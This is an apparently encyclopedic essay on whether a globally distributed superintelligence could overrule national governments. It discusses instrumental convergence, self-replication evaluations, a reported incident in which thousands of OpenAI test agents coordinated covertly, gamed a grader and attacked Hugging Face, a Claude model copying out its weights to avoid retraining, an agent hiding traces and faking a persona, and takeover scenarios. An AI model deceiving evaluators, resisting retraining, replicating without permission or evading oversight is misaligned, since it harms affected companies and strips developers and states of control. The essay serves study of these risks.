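# Could a superintelligence running on computers worldwide overrule national governments?

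## What it would mean for an AI to overrule a state

One risk that researchers associate with advanced artificial intelligence is that a superintelligence running on computers in many countries might gain final authority over governments. A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly every kind of intellectual work, from mathematics and engineering to persuasion and military planning. No one has built one yet. Governments would then lose their sovereignty, which is a state's final say over law and the use of force within its territory. States routinely delegate parts of that authority to courts, central banks and treaty bodies, and they remain sovereign as long as they can take it back.

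States have granted legal personality to corporations, to temples in India and to a river in New Zealand. In *From Slaves to Synths?*, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2026) sees little doubt that a state could also grant it to an AI. He thinks the harder question is whether humanity "will still control the pen", meaning whether humans will still decide who counts as a legal person. That power is roughly what sovereignty amounts to.

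This worry predates the technology. In Isaac Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict", which *Astounding Science Fiction* published in June 1950, four great computers called the Machines manage the economies of the world's four regions in 2052. The World Co-ordinator, Stephen Byerley, learns of small errors in their results and suspects a fault. The Machines are making the errors deliberately to quietly deprive their opponents of jobs and influence, because they reason that humanity fares best under their management. No government falls in the story, and the Machines never refuse an order.

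The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, gave the end point of such stories a name. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It has two powers above all: it can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, taxation and the allocation of territory included. Nothing in this requires a machine. A democratic world republic would qualify, and so would a world dictatorship. A superintelligent machine is one candidate among several, and Bostrom imagines that people might hardly notice it from day to day, because it could enforce a few background conditions such as security and leave everything else alone. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton of some kind,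 partly by extrapolating the long climb from bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states. (Whether that would be a good thing is a separate dispute.)

A singleton is the extreme case. An AI could overrule one small state, or one large state on a single subject, without being a singleton.

### Outwitting, subverting and overruling

People who talk about an AI "taking over" may mean any of three situations, each of which would leave a government in a very different position.

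An AI outwits a government when the government keeps its powers but acts on a false picture. Suppose a regulator tests a new model before licensing it, and the model picks up signs of the test, behaves better than it otherwise would, and gets the licence. A model need not be superintelligent to do this. Paul Christiano, who led AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, said in his November 2026 Hinton Lectures that AI systems already adjust their behaviour to what they think an evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). But the regulator can still withdraw the licence as soon as it discovers the deception.

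An AI subverts a government when the government's own institutions serve the AI instead. For example, a minister might order a data centre closed, but the official responsible doesn't carry out the order because they have come to depend on the system inside it for advice or income. Christiano described something similar on a larger scale, in which an AI recruits human allies, plays people with conflicting goals against each other, and spreads so much confusion that an ordinary person cannot tell a dangerous machine from a government abusing its powers. The institutions still exist, though, and a purge or an election might free them from the AI's control.

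An AI overrules a state when it stops a lawful decision from taking effect and the state has no way to restore that decision. For example, a parliament might vote to shut a system down and the courts might uphold the vote, but the system keeps running whatever loyal officials try, including force. The state's inability to restore its decision is essential to the definition, because states fail to enforce their decisions against smugglers and tax evaders every day without losing sovereignty to them.

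Christiano describes an AI takeover in similar terms. In his definition from the first lecture, quoted in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), AI systems pursuing goals "call the shots", and anyone who tried to stop them, even Donald Trump, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano said this would be "sort of the end of human sovereignty and self-determination" even if nobody died.

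The philosopher Adam Bales (2025), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, points out that one party can have power over another without ever using it. A superintelligence might be able to block any decision of any government but never have done so. Every law would still be in force, and strictly speaking it would have overruled nobody. But a government that can decide only as long as the superintelligence permits it doesn't really have the final say, so a state could lose its sovereignty well before any of its orders failed, and perhaps without finding out.

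### The argument in five premises

Stated as an argument, the concern runs as follows.

1. A superintelligence exists.
2. It persists on hardware in many countries and acts as one agent.
3. Its aims, or its owners' aims, conflict with those of states.
4. It can defeat governments that resist, or governments hand it their powers.
5. Nobody can shut it down in time.

Conclusion: where a government's decisions stand in its way, the superintelligence overrules them.

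The list resembles a better-known argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. He starts with the feasibility of powerful AI agents, moves to the difficulty of giving them the right goals, and ends with the permanent disempowerment of humanity and an existential catastrophe. The conclusion here is weaker, since everyone might still be fed and housed in a world where an AI overrules governments. The list also covers a case that Carlsmith leaves out, in which a system does exactly what its owners tell it to do.

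All five premises have to hold, so doubts compound. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, would give the conclusion about a one in three chance. A sceptic needs to refute only one premise, but how much of the argument survives depends a good deal on which one.

Sceptics about the first premise mostly doubt the date. Paul Christiano, interviewed by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down, and the risk of an AI takeover in the same year nearer to 10% than to 1%. The figure given in Toronto for a takeover within three years, with development at full speed, was "something like a coin flip". The best-documented longer forecast comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, who saw an even chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all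 tasks by 2047, a lower bar than superintelligence (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026).

The survey deserves less weight than its size suggests because it is three years old. Rendall and colleagues note that estimates have dropped quickly since then, and that many people now expect human-level AI within a decade. Christiano's number is one person's judgement about a course that developers and governments could still change. Those who doubt a fast transition also argue that even the most brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change anything. The question is pressing in December 2026 because institutions take years to build and the shorter forecasts leave less time than that. Christiano told the Toronto audience that "our brakes are not good enough" and that developers should slow down until better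 ones exist.

Even if no one builds a superintelligence, weaker AI systems can still mislead officials and strengthen one faction against another. Gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as they come to rely on AI step by step, does not require a superintelligence either.

The definition of superintelligence in the first premise can also settle too much in advance. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence to end in human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods, uses the term in *The Problem* (2024) for AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, "including economic, scientific, and military ones". The fourth premise almost follows from that definition, because a system that surpasses humanity at war can presumably win one. A definition based on intellectual work leaves open how much power such ability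 would give a system over a country that has an army and controls the electricity supply.

Someone who rejects the second premise might argue that such a system could run only in a few enormous data centres, or that its copies would pursue conflicting aims. In the first case, the country hosting the data centres would still be in danger, but other states would keep their freedom to act. Having many systems instead of one is only partly reassuring because, as Bales notes, many AI systems with modest aims might together have the same effect as a single system with a sweeping one.

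Denying the fourth premise means holding that states would win an open contest and would never give their powers away. Even then, an AI could still use deception or subversion, since neither requires winning such a contest. The fifth premise depends largely on what "in time" means. A shutdown that succeeds after three weeks restores the state's authority but doesn't undo what happened in those weeks.

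Philosophers have disagreed most about the third premise. A sceptic who denies it is left with the silent superintelligence described above, which could overrule everybody but has no reason to.

### Why its aims might conflict with those of states

Companies and governments pay for AI that serves their own ends, and Rendall and colleagues expect leaders to keep demanding it. Solving the technical problem of control does not remove the conflict and may sharpen it. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) observe that a fully aligned system by definition pursues human goals, and that some humans would then control it, which would concentrate power to an unprecedented degree. Every government that did not share that control would have reason to worry.

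The other half concerns misaligned AI, meaning a system whose aims differ from those its makers or lawful overseers intended. Researchers speak of a loss of control when AI systems act outside human control in ways no developer or user intended, and they call the system responsible a rogue AI. A system has an aim, in this sense, if its behaviour steers towards some result and around obstacles, whether or not it is conscious.

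Misalignment can arise from ordinary training. Developers reward a system for something they can measure, which is seldom exactly what they want. In a standard example, an agent rewarded for reducing the number of visibly dry tomato plants learned to put a bucket over its head. A system can also learn a goal that fits its training but differs from the intended goal in other settings. An agent trained to open chests with keys learned the goal of collecting keys, and where keys were plentiful it ignored the chests. At the Toronto lectures he hosts, the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that being intelligent and wanting what people want are "two very different things" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*).

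An AI with an odd but harmless goal, such as collecting keys, could still come into conflict with states because of what philosophers call instrumental convergence, the idea that certain means serve almost any end. An agent cannot fetch coffee, cure cancer or make paperclips if someone has switched it off, and money, computing power and information help with all three. So an agent with nearly any goal has some reason to avoid shutdown and gather resources, and the state is the authority most able to order a shutdown or seize resources.

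Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the idea a mathematical form in 2021. They model an agent moving among states of the world, and for each move they count how many ways of shuffling the agent's values among those states would favour it. Fewer shuffles favour shutdown than staying on, because shutdown leads to no other state. Suppose, for example, that a patient agent can end up in any of seven states, including shutdown, and that any of them could be its favourite. Shutdown is the favourite in one seventh of the shuffles, and in the rest the agent does better by staying on.

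In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) accepts the theorem but denies that it shows much about motive. Thorstad's own values could be shuffled to favour robbing an old lady over helping her across the street, but that doesn't show how likely he is to rob her. Counting also gives strange results when the available states change. If the shutdown state is replaced with a large region of harmless states, where the agent can count sheep but never leave, most shuffles favour going in. Either designers can remove the danger by offering agents such a region, or a sensible agent would treat the whole region as equivalent to shutdown, in which case counting states was a poor guide from the start.

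A simpler objection is that even if power would help an agent, it doesn't follow that the agent will pursue it, let alone to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad does not rob banks, because other things matter too. A very intelligent system might likewise find power useful but care more about what getting it would involve. Thorstad adds that language models understand morality fairly well. When asked whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, OpenAI's GPT-4o declined and gave the right reasons.

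That last piece of evidence is weak because it only shows a model explaining in conversation what would be wrong, and a model that can explain why deceit is wrong may still deceive people when it works on a task as an agent. Field recounts a case Christiano described in Toronto, which came from an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute earlier in 2026. An agent built on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on a public software site to complete a challenge. When a human maintainer stood in the way, the agent hid its traces and set up a second persona to argue its case.

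The incident also suggests that Thorstad's third claim sets the bar too high for the question of sovereignty. The agent showed no sign of trying to rule anything. It had a task, and a person was blocking it. To overrule a state, a system would need to treat one lawful order, most likely an order to stop, as the same kind of obstacle, and have the means to get around it. That requires more than a general tendency to acquire resources, but far less than a goal of dominating the world. Thorstad could fairly reply that defying a parliament is very different from bending a rule on a software site, and that a system may well be more reluctant to break rules when the stakes are higher. Nobody has tested whether this holds for a system able to do both.

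Bales points to a different gap, which is that instrumental convergence concerns power to do things, and one party can gain that power without another losing it. A researcher who cures cancer, for example, makes both herself and her patients more capable. An AI has reason to seek power over people only if it can use their labour or has cause to fear them. That seems to require abilities within a certain range, which Bales calls the Goldilocks zone. A less capable system cannot control people, and a more capable one has nothing to gain or fear from them. Force must also work better than trade, and the more radical outcomes mostly presuppose goals that are very wide in scope and never satisfied. Bales judges the existing arguments for these claims speculative and considers the matter unsettled. A system above the Goldilocks zone would still be little reassurance to states, because if it has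 nothing to fear from governments, their orders no longer affect how it operates.

In the most careful reply to the sceptics, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) concedes much of their case. Tarsney assumes an agent that maximises expected utility (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) and whose values are unknown. Power here means the range of outcomes, and of gambles over outcomes, that the agent can bring about. More power is often better for most possible goals, but in many situations the options cannot be ranked by power. For example, an agent might face ten possible outcomes and two options. Option A lets it rule out one outcome and gives equal chances of the other nine. Option B lets it raise the chance of one outcome to 3 in 12, leaving each of the others at 1 in 12. An agent that wants to avoid only one outcome,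 valuing it at 0 and the others at 1, gets an expected utility of 1 from A and about 0.92 from B. An agent that values only one outcome at 1 and the others at 0 gets about 0.11 from A and 0.25 from B. Neither option is better for both agents, so an observer who knows nothing of the agent's goals cannot predict its choice.

The difficulty does not arise with absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. For every agent of this kind, absolute power is at least as good as any other position, and power close to absolute is nearly as attractive. Tarsney's conclusion therefore depends on future systems' chances of gaining near-absolute power. If their chances are good, most will find it tempting, unless their prospects are already very good without it or they would lose a great deal by trying. If they live among many rivals, as people and states do now, and a bid for power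 is dangerous and likely to fail, the convergence argument gives little basis for predicting their conduct. An agent might also be averse to seeking power. To someone completely ignorant of its preferences, that is no likelier than an attraction to power, but developers choose how they train their systems, so ignorance need not be complete.

On this account, the third premise depends partly on the fourth. The better a system's chances of defeating governments, the more of its possible goals give it a reason to try. If a sceptic shows that states would win, it follows that the system would have much less reason to try.

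## Whether one system could persist on many computers and act as one agent

If an AI runs in only one building, a government that finds the building can cut the power. The second premise is that the system runs in many countries at once and still behaves as a single agent, so cutting the power to one building would not stop it. The evidence that a system could run in many countries is much better than the evidence that it would behave as a single agent.

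### What has to be copied

A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. During training, the developer feeds the model enormous amounts of data and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch. Running the finished model, called inference, needs far less hardware. In *The Closing Window*, MIRI researcher Barnett (2026) estimates that a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train, while a cluster of only a few can run it afterwards. The weights of the top open models, which anyone can download, take up about 1 terabyte by Barnett's estimate, so they fit on an ordinary external hard drive.

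A model's weights need other software to run. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts a replica as complete only if it includes the application code and the runtime environment, the programs that run the model and let it use tools. These programs are small compared with the weights and mostly free to download, so copying is limited by access to the weights and to suitable chips.

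As a rough illustration, a link carrying 10 gigabits a second would transfer one terabyte of weights, or 8 trillion bits, in 800 seconds, about 13 minutes. To run at full speed, the model has to fit into the memory of its chips. Sixteen chips of 80 gigabytes each hold 1,280 gigabytes, enough for the weights and some working space. The smallest cluster in Barnett's range for training one model, with 10,000 such chips, could therefore run 625 copies of it after training, each handling many tasks at once. If a superintelligence were ten times as large, transferring its weights would still take little more than two hours, and the same cluster would hold 62 copies.

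Copies also accumulate without anyone planning it. Developers train a model on many machines at once, each with its own weights, and save intermediate versions. Barnett considers it an unsolved problem how a developer or a state could prove to others that it had deleted every copy.

### What scattering gains and what it costs

A single copy of the model can be split across distant machines, but it then runs slowly. Suppose ten machines in different cities each hold a tenth of the model, and a signal takes 50 milliseconds to get from one to the next. The model produces roughly one word at a time, and the computation for each word has to pass through all ten machines before the next word can start. Communication alone then takes half a second per word, so a chain of reasoning 10,000 words long takes nearly an hour and a half. Inside one data centre the delays are thousands of times shorter,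 and the same reasoning takes minutes. It is more practical to keep each copy whole in one place and have the copies exchange messages, which are tiny compared with the model itself.

A system with complete copies in many places survives accidents and raids that would destroy a single installation, because any remaining copy with access to enough chips can restore the others. Copies in different countries also fall under different jurisdictions, so a judge in Ohio can order a data centre there to close but has no authority over one in Malaysia.

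The current location of AI chips removes much of that advantage. Barnett writes that the vast majority of AI chips, measured by performance, are in relatively few large data centres, mostly in the United States. A system might keep a few copies of itself almost anywhere, but if it needed hundreds of thousands of chips, it would have to run in those data centres, under the jurisdiction of a few governments. This concentration is not permanent, because the number of chips in smaller countries is growing quickly and smugglers move some chips without records.

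Training is harder to spread across distant sites than inference. In the standard method, all the chips calculate adjustments to the weights and combine them before starting the next step. The adjustments take up about as much space as the weights themselves, so each exchange over the 10-gigabit link would take 13 minutes. Over a run of 100,000 steps, communication alone would take two and a half years. Newer methods let each site train alone for many steps between exchanges. If the sites exchanged adjustments only once every 500 steps, the same run would need 200 exchanges, which would take less than two days in total. These figures, too, are only illustrative. Barnett reports that frontier companies and smaller groups still publish research on such methods, and warns that the methods might eventually allow someone to train a dangerous model across many small, unmonitored clusters.

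These methods save bandwidth but not computation. A training run still needs 10,000 or 100,000 chips, and every site needs enough memory for the whole model plus the values that training has to track. Algorithmic progress, the discovery of ways to reach the same ability with less computation, could change this. Barnett cites estimates of its rate ranging from threefold to sixtyfold a year. At threefold, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 120 in four years. At sixtyfold, it would need fewer than 200 after one year.

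A superintelligence cut off from the large data centres would therefore be limited, at first, to roughly the abilities it had when it left. Its copies could take notes, build tools and retrain themselves a little, but any developer that still had a big data centre could train something better. The developer's advantage might not last, because a superintelligence would presumably be very good at AI research. As Barnett notes, models that can automate such research could drive rapid algorithmic progress through inference alone, and that progress would reduce their need for large data centres.

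### Company fleets and unauthorised copies

Nearly all the copies of frontier models in use today are lawful. A company runs them in data centres that it owns or rents, often in several countries, and can change their weights or stop them. A ministry that wants action taken on the system therefore knows which company to contact. Unauthorised copies have no such owner. They arise when somebody steals the weights or deliberately sets an open model loose, or when the system copies itself to computers outside the company's control, and they run on computing power that they steal or pay for.

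A superintelligence would be far better off running on its maker's fleet of computers than as unauthorised copies elsewhere. The fleet has more chips than those copies could easily assemble, and its paying customers would object if it were shut down. Unauthorised copies would matter mainly as a fallback, in case the owner or a government tried to stop the fleet.

In November 2024, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, analysed how unauthorised copies of a model could spread, though no model could yet do what this required. In its threat model, people first lose control of a model's weights. Agents running on those weights then obtain money and computing power, copy themselves onto the new machines, and survive efforts to shut them down. METR found no decisive barrier to a large population of such agents. Its researchers disagreed about whether relatively weak agents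 would ever acquire the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, a common data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The 625 copies in the example above run on a cluster of that size.

Researchers have since tested several of the stages. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on tasks that mimic the steps of self-replication, such as buying time on a cloud provider's computers. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the best model of early 2023 succeeded on fewer than 5% of attempts, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded on more than 60%. The models did best at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install themselves on new machines and stay there. AISI judged that they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) also reports significant obstacles to copies that persist. The models tested had trouble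 retaining context and making decisions together.

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told agents to break into a particular server and set up a working copy of a model there without further help. Excluding runs in which the model refused, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded 6% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, succeeded 81% of the time. The success rate of OpenAI's models rose from 0% to 33% between August 2025 and March 2026. Qwen3.6-27B, a small open model that runs on a single data-centre chip, also reached 33%. In one demonstration, it started in Canada and copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with each copy launching the attack that produced the next.

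Only the Qwen agents copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models ran in their developers' data centres throughout and could not reach their own weights, so they installed an open Qwen model on the target instead. Their developers could have ended the process at any time. With the largest Qwen model, the original succeeded in 19% of runs, its copies in 9% and the copies of those copies in 6%, although the targets also differed at each stage.

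Low success rates like these would not by themselves stop a population of copies from growing. Air and colleagues found that one replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, and they cite a median of ten days for a company to notice an intruder. A copy that spent an hour on each attempt and succeeded one time in ten would produce 24 new copies in those ten days, if it could find enough vulnerable machines. Finding them is probably the main limit. Air and colleagues expect this too, but they did not test it. They built each target with a single easy flaw and no defences, and they told the agent where each target was. On the open internet, an agent would have to find such machines itself, and few publicly reachable servers have suitable chips.

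People told these agents to replicate, so it remains unclear whether an agent would do so unasked. Air and colleagues report that AISI saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations. They also describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When given an opportunity, the model copied out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. At least in that model, the tendency to do so depended heavily on what it expected to happen to it.

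In October 2026 Anthropic warned that small models might be only months from copying themselves onto cheap household devices. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 and stronger models replicated from start to finish in tests from which the company had removed some security steps, while models with fewer than 30 billion weights struggled to complete the process. In one experiment Anthropic ran a small model across 15 television set-top boxes. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) records the objection that the controlling model ran elsewhere, so the experiments did not show self-replication. The objection is a good one, because copies directed by a model in a data centre stop being independent as soon as someone finds that model.

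Together, the tests make it likely that some AI agents will persist without permission. It is less clear whether a superintelligence could do the same. The agents that can spread most easily are small enough to run almost anywhere, but so far they are also the least able to cause a state trouble. A system that needed two full servers of expensive chips for each copy could run in fewer places, although it would be much better at gaining access to them.

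### When copies count as one agent

If the copies do persist, they act as one agent to the extent that they share aims, communicate well enough to coordinate, and do not defect when one of them could do better alone. Armies and companies meet these conditions imperfectly and still get a great deal done.

Identical weights help copies of a model act as one agent. The copies have had the same training and tend to interpret a situation in the same way. Each can predict what another will do by considering what it would do in the other's place, so they can coordinate to some extent even without a connection. Human conspirators have to find one another and build trust, but copies of a model might need to do less of both.

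Copies with identical weights can still have different aims, because an aim can refer to whoever has it. Two copies that each want the world to contain more paperclips want the same thing, but if each wants its own work to get top marks, their aims can conflict. Context can also change a copy's aims. One copy may have spent a month advising a hospital while another spent it inside an army, with different instructions and different people trying to persuade them. If the copies retrain themselves separately, their weights will diverge too. If someone cuts the links between them, each has to guess whether the old plan still applies.

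Similarity is also a weakness. Copies of one model are liable to make the same mistake together, while a group of people with different backgrounds will often include somebody who spots it. An argument or trick that works on one copy will probably work on the rest.

### The Hugging Face incident

Until the summer of 2026, most work on this question was theoretical. In July, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and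 collaboration* (2026), is the best evidence so far of how copies of a model behave when they find each other.

About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a single unreleased research model. They understood each other very quickly. The investigators often saw an agent grasp a message that seemed to contain too little context to make sense, and they suggest this may be because the agents were instances of the same or similar AIs. Two agents apparently invented personal mailboxes independently, about five hours apart.

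The agents also divided up the work. One coordinator sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments while it was active, and the agents that received them passed parts on to others. The coordinator had taken over its project from the agent that began it, which was running out of time and handed over a full set of notes so the work continued. A few days before, OpenAI had wiped an earlier message board while repairing an outage, without recognising the board's significance, but new agents soon built another.

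The collective could also cope with a missing member. When the agent in charge of a shared file stopped responding, a second agent looked up how long a third had waited in a similar case, announced a countdown, and took over when nobody objected. When the first agent returned, it thanked the second.

Some agents risked failing their own task so that others could learn something. This partly resembles a single agent sacrificing one of its parts, but many of the volunteers believed that the grader would disqualify them anyway, so they thought they had little to lose. One agreed to such an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours, and another agent pressed it to keep its word. The agent that devised one family of these experiments called off its own when it judged the risk to its score too high. Still, METR did not notice agents trying to benefit from others' work without contributing,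 and the records contain many cases where an agent helped another and gained nothing by it.

Other evidence suggests that the agents did not act as one, even if they were copies of the same system. Agents overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to pause. One announced a risky step and allowed about 40 seconds for objections. After a case of mistaken identity, agents began signing messages cryptographically so that others could check who had sent them, but at least one agent then acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

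Some of the agents refused to take part. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that read the messages, called the activity unethical and left, and a few that took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. These were a small minority. Of the 533 agents already on the message board when the attack began, more than 90% took part. But they show that copies with identical weights can act differently, even in nearly the same situation.

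The agents also made a collective mistake. They had worked out the answers to their tasks early on, but they had read that the grader would check how they got them. Most of their later effort, including the attack, went into looking for a way to fool this check, which OpenAI was not using. Hundreds of agents shared the false belief for days and gained nothing from it.

This last fact supports a narrow reading of the incident, in which the agents were cheating on a test and their cheating escalated. OpenAI identifies cheating as a main cause. Of the tasks that the agents discussed, 93% came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and some tasks in the test cannot be solved by the permitted method. Of 100 agents METR examined that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the grader, and 21 gave helping their peers or the collective as a reason. (AI systems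 classified the agents, and the investigators did not have time to check the results closely.) The agents also lacked the safeguards of a released product. OpenAI found that the tendency to break into infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, considers the incident a major warning and possibly the last clear one. Cotra places it more than halfway from the simple test-cheating of early 2026 to a full AI takeover. In Cotra's account of the remaining steps, agents would set up copies that their developer did not know about, disable whatever was meant to detect them, and recruit newer, stronger models. They would end up controlling the company, on which governments and armies would by then depend. Cotra thought in August that frontier agents could probably take the first of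 these steps within six months.

Cotra does not dispute the motive that the investigators established, and OpenAI also calls the incident a "warning shot". The two readings differ on how reassuring it is that the agents' aim was so small. It should not reassure us much, because the agents were only trying to get a better score, and they broke into another company even though many of them recognised that the attack was outside their instructions. Some drifted from their own task to gathering access and credentials that might be useful to the group. The incident makes it more plausible that many copies would work together to get around an obstacle, including a government's order.

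The narrow reading is better supported on whether the agents would stay united. They had a common cause because they were all stuck in the same place and feared the same grader. One agent, which had coordinated much of the earlier work on fooling the grader but did not lead the attack, seemed to lose interest when the attack turned up no link to the programs used in the test. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment for reasons METR could not determine. All eleven leading organisers of the attack were gone by that morning, and activity declined. The agents had been running on OpenAI's computers for as long as OpenAI's test allowed, and METR describes no effort by them to keep running after it ended.

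"More than half the way" is also one person's estimate, on an undefined scale. The remaining step, from a week of improvised cooperation to a hidden presence that survives audits and new model versions, may be the larger one. However, OpenAI's security staff did not connect the agents with the attack until July 20, even though the agents were trying to deceive an automatic grader and made little effort to hide from people. By then, other agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

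There were more than a thousand very long transcripts, so the investigators left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model that had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but could not rule them out.

### Whether different companies' AIs would cooperate

The copies discussed so far all come from one developer. Several rival superintelligences could make governments safer by restraining one another, but they might also collude. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, an American and a Chinese system, both misaligned, secretly strike a bargain and present it to their governments as a peace treaty. The successor they jointly design serves neither country.

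Such a deal does not require the systems to have similar goals. If each expects governments to shut it down or retrain it, it has a reason to prefer some control over the future to none. But each would need some assurance that the other would keep its side of the deal once governments could no longer stop them, and either could report the deal to its own government and ask for a reward. A government that can make credible offers therefore has some chance of breaking up a coalition, though that chance shrinks if the systems can inspect each other's workings better than people can.

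*Rogue Replication Timeline*, another writer's alternative branch of the same scenario, describes many separate agents instead of a coalition. By its fictional November 2026, some 100,000 unauthorised copies are at large. About 70% of them are earning money, many for the people who launched them, 20% are waging cyberwarfare with resources from states, and only 3% have destructive goals. AIs from American and Chinese companies help hunt down the worst of them, and the constant trouble pushes governments to work together. The story's dates have already slipped, and its percentages are guesses. Still, unauthorised copies would begin with whatever purposes people gave them, and many of those purposes would conflict. No single one of these agents could overrule a state, though a weak state might find them collectively nearly as hard to govern as one that could.

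The Hugging Face incident offers a little evidence about whether different AI systems would cooperate. About 5% of the agents in it were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, and they worked alongside the research model without apparent difficulty. Both models came from OpenAI, so they may have shared much of their training. OpenAI had trained models to work in teams on some tasks, and it believes that the unauthorised communication grew out of that training. Other developers also build agents that work in teams. METR mentions that improvised message boards have also appeared in incidents with other companies' agents, but nobody has yet documented rival companies' systems cooperating against the people in charge of them.

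The agents were also easy to recruit. In one case, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because nobody had asked it to attack them. Another agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and ran the code. OpenAI concluded that its agents were not discerning about whom they work with, and it is now training them to distrust such instructions. An agent that will follow a stranger's orders might also follow orders from another company's AI, or from a police officer who had found the message board. This makes such a collective easy to infiltrate as well as to assemble. A superintelligence would presumably be harder to fool, and its copies would have better ways to recognise one another.

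## Whether it could get the better of a government that resists

Even if copies of an AI survived in many countries, to overrule a state that resists it would still have to defeat people who command police forces, armies and increasingly capable AIs of their own.

### From intellect or numbers to power

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that a big enough lead in intellect could become a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough of a lead in technology and other resources to dominate the world. An AI that is better than people at AI research would improve itself, and each improvement would make it better at the next. It would then apply its abilities to other ways of winning conflicts. Holden Karnofsky summarised the argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), on the blog Cold Takes, and gave examples such as hacking, manipulating people, making money, and designing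 weapons that are cheap to build and can beat existing armies. Such an AI would also plan well enough never to attempt a takeover that people might detect and stop.

How much a lead matters depends on the speed of progress. Rendall and colleagues quote a forecast by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that a century's worth of technological progress in a decade "seems likely" if developers keep scaling AI without agreeing to slow down. At that rate, a six-month lead over rival AIs would equal five years of ordinary progress. Weapons five years newer than the enemy's don't usually decide a war by themselves. A six-month lead would equal fifty years of ordinary progress only if progress ran at a hundred times its ordinary pace. Spies might also steal the new technology before it made much difference. Against a single weak government, though, a much smaller lead might be enough.

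Karnofsky himself thought that AIs could defeat humanity without superhuman intellect if, for whatever reason, they all tried to do so together. Even if each AI could do only what a skilled person working remotely from a computer can do, he thought they could win because there would be so many of them. Most people would worry about a huge population of hostile experts on another planet, even if those experts could reach Earth only through the internet, and AIs without bodies would be in much the same position.

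The estimate of the number of copies assumes that training the first such system, around 2036, would take 10^30 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 30 zeros) and that running one copy would take 10^14 operations per second. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, so the computing power that trained the system could run about 300 million copies for a year each. That is over 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent hardware for more copies.

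Karnofsky's assumption about how much computation training would take now looks far too high. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate of about 5 × 10^26 operations for Grok-3, one of the largest models of early 2025. That is some 2,000 times less than Karnofsky assumed, and models have improved a great deal since. If training takes less computation, such a system could arrive sooner, but the computing power used to train it could run fewer copies. With 5 × 10^26 operations, Karnofsky's calculation gives about 150,000 copies for a year. A copy can work all 8,760 hours of the year, while an office worker puts in perhaps 1,800, so these copies would do the work of roughly 700,000 people, which is closer to the staff of one large government than to the population of a rival civilisation.

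However, Karnofsky counted only the hardware used to train the system. Developers now also run large data centres just to serve customers, and OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in the single test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. The number of copies could therefore be well above 150,000, and it would grow with every new data centre.

Outnumbering a government's forces often isn't enough to defeat it, though. In every country civilians far outnumber the police and the army, and most governments survive because civilians seldom act together against them. Karnofsky assumes that the AIs would act together, including those that governments had enlisted to help. Copies of one model seem more likely than people to do so, but some of the Hugging Face agents refused to join the attack.

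### Outwitting a government

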